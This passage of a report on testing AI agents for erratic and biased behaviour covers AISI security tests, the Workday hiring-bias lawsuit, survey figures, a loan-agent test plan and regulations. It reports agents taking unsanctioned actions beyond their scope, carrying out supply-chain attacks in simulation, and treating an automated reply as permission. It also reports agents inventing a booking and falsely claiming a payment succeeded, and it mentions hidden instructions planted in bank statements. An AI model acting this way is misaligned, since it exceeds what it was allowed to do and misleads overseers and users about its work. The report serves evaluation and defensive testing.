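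The runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The intervals therefore understate the uncertainty. If the runs had been independent and Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally prone to such actions, a difference as large as the one in the table would occur only about 2% of the time. Since the runs were not independent, the evidence for a difference is weaker than that 2% implies.

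The test conditions also limit how far the rates apply to ordinary use. The public cannot use these models in the configurations AISI tested. Mistakes in some prompts led agents to believe they could solve the challenge only by going beyond its scope, which may have encouraged them to do so. But some agents also went beyond the scope when they had everything they needed. No one had specifically told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their internet use. AISI has not established when the agents understood that their actions were real.

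A lender therefore cannot use the 8% rate to estimate how often its loan agent will attack somebody. The rates are more useful to an evaluator planning similar security tests with the same models. If Mythos 5 takes unsanctioned actions in 21% of runs, ten independent runs have about a 90% chance of including at least one with such actions. A short trial on a simulated internet could have warned AISI, provided the agent behaved the same way there as on the real internet.

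AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes later simulations of this kind. A language model imitated the whole environment, so the agents could not affect anything outside it. The classifiers were off again. AISI looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker puts malicious code into software that other people will install.

Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol is not directly comparable with the 3% in the table, which covers any unsanctioned action, including unsuccessful ones. GPT-6 Astra still completed some attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope.

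GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, while the other two models never did. It received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A confirmation step like Operator's is therefore of little use unless somebody reads the request and can refuse it.

AISI says the main weakness of these results is that models may behave differently when they notice signs of a simulation. It also acknowledges that a test based on past incidents can find only similar failures.

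### Bias claims over hiring software

The best-known legal dispute about automated hiring is *Mobley v. Workday*, which began in 2023. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with disabilities, says that employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, in several cases within hours. He and other applicants allege discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability. Workday denies the allegations.

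Mobley's record illustrates how little one person can learn from rejections. If qualified applicants have a 2% chance of getting through each time, about 13% of those who apply 100 times will be rejected every time. If the chance is 5%, only 0.6% will be. Applicants do not know their actual chance. A rejection within hours suggests that software made or influenced the decision, but not that it was biased.

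The dispute is about older screening software, not agents. *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the law firm Duane Morris, names the tools as Candidate Skills Match, which compares a résumé with a job's requirements; Spotlight, which rates how well an application matches the job; and Fetch, which searches an employer's past applicants for suggestions. These tools score or retrieve applications, whereas a hiring agent might also decide which documents to request or whom to contact. Evidence of bias in these tools would not show that such an agent is biased, although the same statistical comparison could be made of the agent's decisions.

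The applicants are relying on disparate impact, a legal theory that requires them to show that the tools put a protected group at a disadvantage, but not that Workday intended to discriminate. Workday says its technology looks only at qualifications, not at traits such as race or age. Even if that is true, the tools could still produce a disparity. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports that Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss a claim about indirect signs such as gaps in employment, which may be more common among people with disabilities.

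Suppose a tool passes 50% of applicants without an employment gap and 20% of those with one. If 30% of disabled applicants and 10% of others have a gap, the tool will pass 41% of disabled applicants and 47% of others, even if no application mentions disability. An audit that changed only the applicants' names would not detect this difference.

The court has not yet decided whether thousands of applicants can bring their claims together. According to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026), more than 15,000 people have joined the part of the case about age. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to dissolve that group and refuse the applicants' request for a wider class action, which could include millions of people. The hearing on the wider class is due in March 2027. No court has yet ruled that the tools discriminate.

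Workday argues that its customers set up the software differently and make their own hiring decisions, so the applicants' situations are not comparable. The applicants say that the tools apply common screening logic across employers, so a court can answer the question once for everyone. This dispute involves a real statistical problem, which a hypothetical example shows.

| | Pass rate, all ages | Share of younger applicants who apply there | Share of older applicants who apply there |
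|---|---|---|---|
| Employer 1 | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Employer 2 | 10% | 20% | 80% |

Neither employer's tool treats older applicants differently, but 42% of younger applicants pass overall and only 18% of older ones do. Pooling the applications would create a large disparity that neither employer caused. An analyst can avoid this by comparing applicants for the same job and then combining the results. That would require the scores of everyone who applied, including younger applicants and successful older ones. Data from the 15,000 people who joined the case cannot be enough, because they chose to take part and all belong to the group alleging harm.

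Published bias audits of hiring tools, such as those required in New York City, can cover more applicants, but they usually compare selection rates between groups of real people. These comparisons can miss a bias that depends on an employer's settings, and a difference in qualifications can look like bias. Each audit also covers only one period. A study of a live hiring agent would face the same problems. It would also need to record the agent's steps before each decision, because an agent can treat two applicants very differently and still reach the same decision about both.

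Some evidence may exist that outsiders cannot see. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports a June 2026 ruling that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data, because attorney-client privilege protected the data. The company says it tests its products rigorously, but the applicants cannot check the results.

Few people have sued over such tools. One explanation, according to experts cited in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*, a French news report, is that many applicants do not know that employers use AI. In Hoff's *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (2026), the applicants argue that expense and complexity would make individual lawsuits unrealistic. The small number of cases is therefore weak evidence that bias is rare.

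### Where the survey figures come from

Surveys can ask companies about failures that never became news, but the survey figure in GMU CARE's brief should not count as evidence of how often agents misbehave. The brief opens by claiming that 82% of US companies have reported agents behaving unexpectedly, then later gives the figure as 82% of companies that use agents. According to a note at the end, the figure comes from a November 2025 poll by Gravitee, and the poll is not independent research. Gravitee sells software for managing agents, so it benefits if companies worry about them.

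An independent survey asking the same question would not measure reliability well either. The poll's definition of unexpected behaviour ranged from an incorrect decision to a security breach. Suppose an agent makes the right decision 99.8% of the time and its errors are independent. A company that uses it for 1,000 decisions has an 86% chance of seeing at least one error, while a company that uses it for 100 has an 18% chance. The share of companies that have ever seen an error would therefore depend mostly on how much they use agents.

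Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic user survey of over 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. Anthropic is also a vendor, and the finding is about people's worries about AI in general, so it doesn't provide a failure rate for agents.

Lists of incidents also need to be checked against their sources. The main text of the George Mason brief blames an agent for exposing the records of 483,126 patients of Catholic Health, a healthcare provider. A note in the same brief attributes the exposure to a misconfigured database at a company that supplies AI agents, and says it was not a fully autonomous action by an agent. Anyone counting incidents from the main text would count this as an agent failure, although the misconfigured database would have exposed the records even if the company had never built an agent.

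## Pre-deployment test plans and what regulators require

A lender has to test its loan agent before release, rather than wait for incident reports to show whether it is erratic or biased. One set of runs can measure both faults. A workable plan is to run three repeats of every combination of 24 invented applicants, six versions of each applicant's name and two wordings of the lender's instructions, for a total of 864 runs.

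### Three comparisons from the same runs

The lender can use every run in all three comparisons below.

| What the lender measures | What stays the same | What changes | Size of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run variation | Applicant, name, wording | Nothing | 864 pairs of runs |
| Sensitivity to wording | Applicant, name | Wording | 1,296 pairs of runs |
| Group disparity | Applicant, wording | Name | Six group averages, each over 144 runs |

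If identical runs disagree 10% of the time and runs with different wordings disagree 14% of the time, the wording adds 4 percentage points to the 10% noise floor. By the earlier formula for flip rates, those 4 points, or 0.04, are the average squared difference in an applicant's chance of approval between wordings. The square root of 0.04 is 0.2, so changing the wording typically moves an applicant's chance by about 20 percentage points.

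To test for group disparity, the lender averages the six runs for each applicant under each name, then shuffles the six averages within each applicant, as in the randomisation test described earlier. Shuffling individual runs would be riskier, because a reaction to one name can affect all six runs that use it.

With a 10% noise floor, the plan has about an 80% chance of detecting a 7-point gap in approval rates between two groups chosen in advance. Detecting a 3-point gap would take about six times as many runs. Adding applicants would be more useful than repeating runs on the same ones, since the agent may treat some kinds of applicant more unequally than others. The lender should also calculate the gap for each wording separately, although each wording has only half the runs, which raises the detectable gap to about 10 points.

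A statistician could fit a single generalised linear mixed model to all 864 runs to estimate the effects of applicant, name and wording at the same time. NIST, the US standards agency, applied such models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks and found that, in many cases, the mixed models quantified uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

One weakness of using two wordings is that they test only a single change, which might be unusually harmless or harmful. The lender could instead write 24 wordings and use a different one for each applicant. This would take no extra runs, but a person would have to check that every wording has the same meaning as the original.

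### Realistic tools and applicants

A joint test by the government AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea shows how the test environment can distort results. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes the test, which examined whether agents would leak sensitive data during ordinary work, with no attacker involved. Each institute built its own version of the test and ran three unnamed models ten times on each of 12 routine tasks, such as handling a refund or booking a flight.

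The agents used widely available tools, mostly connected to local copies of services. The tools returned irrelevant and sensitive records along with the useful ones, so the agents had to decide what to read and pass on. A test of a loan agent should likewise include full credit records and bank statements, because an agent given only a summary would have no chance to misuse them.

Agents rarely said they were in a simulation, and only in the flight-booking task. When the booking site would not open in one run, the agent decided it was in a test environment, invented a reservation and prepared to add the flights to a calendar. A loan agent might similarly invent a credit record if a mock credit bureau failed in an obviously artificial way, and the lender could not tell from the test whether the agent would do the same in real use.

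Another model played the user, and it was not always reliable. When an agent said it could not find a reservation, the simulated user made up a confirmation number, flight times and a price. The researchers reduced such fabrications by giving the simulated user more information about each task. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, the simulated user started acting as an assistant.

When a model plays the applicant in a test for group disparity, it may write differently for different groups if it is given the applicant's name. The loan agent might then be responding to the writing rather than the name. The lender can prevent this by using the same scripted answers for all six names.

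The name must also match in every record the agent can open, including the credit report, payslips and email address. An agent that finds "Emily" on the application and "Lakisha" on the credit report may reasonably flag the application as possible fraud. The lender should start each run with an empty memory. It should also put the runs in random order, so that a change in the model or its server during the test does not affect one group more than another.

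### Logs, automated judges and severity

The lender should log every tool call and its result, along with the model version, instructions and date, because an agent's own account may be wrong. In one of the flight-booking runs, an agent clicked "Pay" and reported that the payment had gone through, although the browser still showed the payment page. It then added two flights to a calendar and told the user that the booking was complete. A loan agent could similarly claim to have checked an applicant's employer when it had not.

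The lender can also use the logs to test for disparities that arise before the decision, by counting how many extra documents the agent requested under each name and applying the same shuffling test to those counts. The agent should not be able to edit the log. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST's October 2026 principles for managing agents' identities include a tamper-evident record that the agent cannot alter.

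A language model can help review hundreds of logs. Baek and colleagues used one to answer narrow questions about each run, such as whether an email disclosed a password, and had people check a tenth of the runs. The model's answers matched the reviewers' on 99.3% of criteria in Singapore's sample and 95.6% in South Korea's. In one disagreement, the model's answer credited an agent with protecting sensitive data in files it had never opened. The human reviewer said the run had not tested how the agent handled that data.

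The researchers excluded safety questions about steps an agent never reached, and counted the exclusions. For one model on one set of tasks, they excluded 19% of the questions. A lender needs the same count, because an agent that never opens bank statements will appear to handle them carefully.

The lender should also remove the applicant's name from the log before the judge reads it. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues found that models assessing call-centre workers changed their answers in response to irrelevant details, so a judge could add a disparity of its own. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends checking the grader for bias and comparing automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample.

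Each failure then needs a severity level. For a loan agent, these might be:

- **Minor.** The agent asks for a document it doesn't need.
- **Medium.** It quotes the wrong interest rate, but a loan officer can correct the offer.
- **Severe.** It sends one applicant's records to another, or moves money without authorisation.

The lender should decide before testing which results would block release, then report the number of failures at each level. Finding no severe failures in all 864 runs would rule out severe failure rates above about 0.35%, but only for applicants like the 24 in the test.

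Blocked attempts should be counted too. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises American guidance that defines a "near-miss" as an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If a loan agent tries to open another customer's file and the software blocks it, no harm results, but the lender learns that the agent may try to open files it shouldn't.

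### Updates and staged release

The lender should repeat the test whenever the model, instructions or scaffold changes. The Singapore–Korea results show why a new scaffold needs testing even if the model is the same. The table gives the share of runs that met every correctness and safety criterion.

| Model | Singapore's tasks, Singapore's system | Singapore's tasks, Korea's system | Korea's tasks, Singapore's system | Korea's tasks, Korea's system |
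|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17% | 15% | 21% | 20% |
| B | 58% | 35% | 36% | 32% |
| C | 23% | 27% | 19% | 18% |

Baek and colleagues conclude that results are hard to reproduce with independently built systems. The clearest example is model B, whose score on Singapore's tasks differed by 23 points between the two systems. The other five differences were less than 5 points each. Model B handled data safely in nearly every run of Singapore's tasks on both systems, so the gap came mainly from how often it did the job correctly. Each set had only six tasks, so one or two could account for much of the gap.

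After an update, the lender should run the old and new versions on the same files during the same period, if the old version is still available. It should also retest on a schedule, because a model can change without a new version name, as Gemini 2.5 Flash appeared to do in the mock shop.

A staged release can then reveal problems that a test with 24 invented applicants could not. First, the agent processes real applications, but loan officers make the decisions and the software blocks every letter. Next, the agent recommends decisions, which an officer must approve. If the results remain good, the agent can decide small loans alone while officers check a random sample.

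Each stage must be long enough to reveal rare but severe failures. If such a failure occurs in one application in 1,000, a stage needs about 3,000 applications to have a 95% chance of including one. The lender could also rerun some of the real files from the first stage with the names changed. But it cannot learn from that stage how applicants would respond to the agent's letters, because nobody receives them.

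### What the plan would still miss

An agent could pass all three comparisons and still make bad decisions. If it rejected every seasonal worker under every name and wording, it would look consistent and even-handed. To catch such errors, the lender would need experienced loan officers to judge the 24 applications independently. Repayment records would be a useful check later, but they exist only for people who received loans.

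Changing names also leaves some group disparities untested. The six name versions signal race and gender but not age or disability, and the plan does not vary indirect signs of group membership, such as an address or an employment gap. A tester could vary those too, but some may be relevant to the loan. An employment gap, for example, can affect a person's ability to repay, so the right decision might differ between two files that differ only in that gap.

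The test applicants are honest, but a real applicant might hide instructions to the agent in a bank statement. Incident counts can also miss this attack. According to National Law Review, the American guidance uses the term "control incident" for significant actions that nobody directed the agent to take. The guidance treats an action caused by hidden instructions as "instructed", so it would not count as a control incident. The lender should test for this attack separately and record it under a different heading.

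Each run starts with an empty memory, so the plan cannot detect a bias that builds up over months of use. It also assumes that the agent behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test.

### How much existing benchmarks cover

A lender may still need to do this work even if its agent did well on a published benchmark. In *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues checked whether such benchmarks are adequate for government agencies, which, like lenders, must treat people fairly and explain their decisions. They reviewed 1,304 papers and kept 518 that presented a benchmark for agents.

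Of the 518 papers, 308 used realistic tasks, and 94 of those also linked the tasks into a process in which later steps depended on earlier ones. Only eight of the 94 concerned public-sector work, and none of the eight reported both cost and fairness. Only one of the 518 papers reported both measures, so a private lender that dropped the public-sector requirement would still have at most one benchmark to use.

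Cost appeared in 20.7% of the papers and fairness in 1.9% (about ten). The researchers defined fairness broadly. One of their examples compares an agent's performance across 11 languages. This is useful, but it would not show whether the agent rejects more applicants with Black-sounding names. Most of the papers that reported fairness presented specialised safety or bias tests, and only two added it to a benchmark with another main purpose.

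A language model sorted the papers, and the researchers compared its labels with their own on a sample of 54. They argue that its mistakes are unlikely to have hidden a benchmark that met every requirement, because it generally marked requirements as met more often than they did. Their figures support this for realism and linked processes, but the model found public-sector relevance less often than they did (in 15.2% of papers, compared with 23.5%), and cost slightly less often. It could therefore have missed such a benchmark. The conclusion that fairness measures are rare is safer, because the model and the researchers found them at almost the same rate.

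The review does not show how many benchmarks repeat runs or reword tasks. Rystrøm and colleagues considered robustness important but left it out because papers defined it in too many different ways. The Singapore–Korea test included repeated runs and working tools but did not measure group disparity. AgentFairBench measured disparity and repeated its calls, but its tools did not work. A lender that wanted to measure disparity in an agent with working tools would have to combine the two designs.

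Developers' own reports have a similar gap. In 2025, OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5 and Anthropic published one for Claude Opus 4.5, each describing the model's safety tests. Both companies measured social bias with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. A question might mention a grandfather and his grandson and ask which of them struggled with a phone. If the text gives no clue, the right answer is that nobody can tell.

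Anthropic also compared the model's responses to matched requests from opposing political viewpoints. These tests examine only the model's answers, so a model could answer every BBQ question correctly and still ask one group for more documents when acting as a loan agent. Developers also often average an agent's scores over several attempts, which hides how often the agent succeeded on some attempts at a task and failed on others. Developers who already have repeated runs could publish that figure with little extra work.

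### What official documents ask for

In January 2026, NIST invited comments on AI 800-2, a draft guide to testing language models and agents, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Researchers at Princeton University, where Rabanser and colleagues developed their reliability measures, replied in March with *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026). Singapore published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI the same year. This section also covers two laws, the EU's AI Act and New York City's Local Law 144 on automated hiring tools.

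| Document | Repeated runs | Measure of disparity in decisions | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI 800-2 draft | Optional | Not required | No |
| Princeton University's response | Requested | Not requested | No |
| Singapore's framework | Recommended | Not specified | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Not specified | Not specified, but providers must check data for bias | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
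| New York City's Local Law 144 | Not required | Required | Yes, for hiring and promotion |

None of the five asks for both repeated runs and a disparity measure.

According to Princeton University's response, the NIST draft treats the number of attempts per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. That is reasonable for estimating average accuracy, since a tester with a fixed budget may learn more from new tasks than from repeats. But running each task only once can't show whether an agent would make the same decision again, however many tasks are tested. The Princeton researchers therefore want repeated runs to be a basic requirement.

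They also ask testers to reword tasks, simulate faults, compare the agent's confidence with its results, and report the worst failures as well as the average. They regard published transcripts as essential for judging safety. Their own transcripts from the airline test showed that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations, which final accuracy scores would not have revealed. These proposals would cover most of the loan plan's tests for unpredictability but none of its tests for group disparity.

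In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, Singapore and the EU, published guidance that builds on the NIST draft but excludes tests of agents. For those, it refers readers to the NIST draft and to Rabanser and colleagues' paper. It also excludes tests of how likely a system is to behave in a certain way, which would include tests for a tendency to favour one group.

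Singapore's framework is closer to the loan plan. It recommends testing whole workflows repeatedly under varied conditions, then releasing the agent gradually and continuing to monitor it. It lists biased or unfair actions among the risks of agents but leaves organisations to decide how to measure them.

The EU AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so the loan agent would fall under the rules that start in December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products such as machinery start in August 2028. Article 10 requires providers to look for, and take steps against, biases in their training, validation and testing data that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Checking the data is useful, but an agent tested on balanced data can still make unequal decisions.

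Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifetime. It does not define consistency as giving the same answer to the same case. A loan agent that decided borderline applications at random could have the same average accuracy every month, and the lender might argue that this was consistent performance. For systems that keep learning after release, the article also requires measures against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. An agent that consulted its own past decisions could create such a loop, although it is less clear whether saving decisions in memory counts as learning.

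New York City's Local Law 144 has the most specific disparity measure. Employers there may use an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor takes each group's selection rate, or the share of the group scoring above the median, and divides it by the highest group's rate. Groups are defined by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The employer must publish a summary of the audit, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

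This law does not cover loan agents. Even for a hiring agent, the required audit would not have to use matched sets or repeated runs, so it would have the weaknesses of such comparisons described earlier.

The latest American documents deal with other problems. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), published by NIST, NSA and CISA in October, sets out ten voluntary practices for incidents in which agents act outside their instructions, mainly during training and testing. They include monitoring agents, keeping evidence and strengthening containment before work resumes. In November, NIST released another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment until February 22. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that federal agencies must now use for AI, and uplift is how much AI improves people's ability to do a task. A lender might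 use an uplift study to test whether loan officers make better decisions with the agent than without it, but would still need separate tests for variation and disparity.
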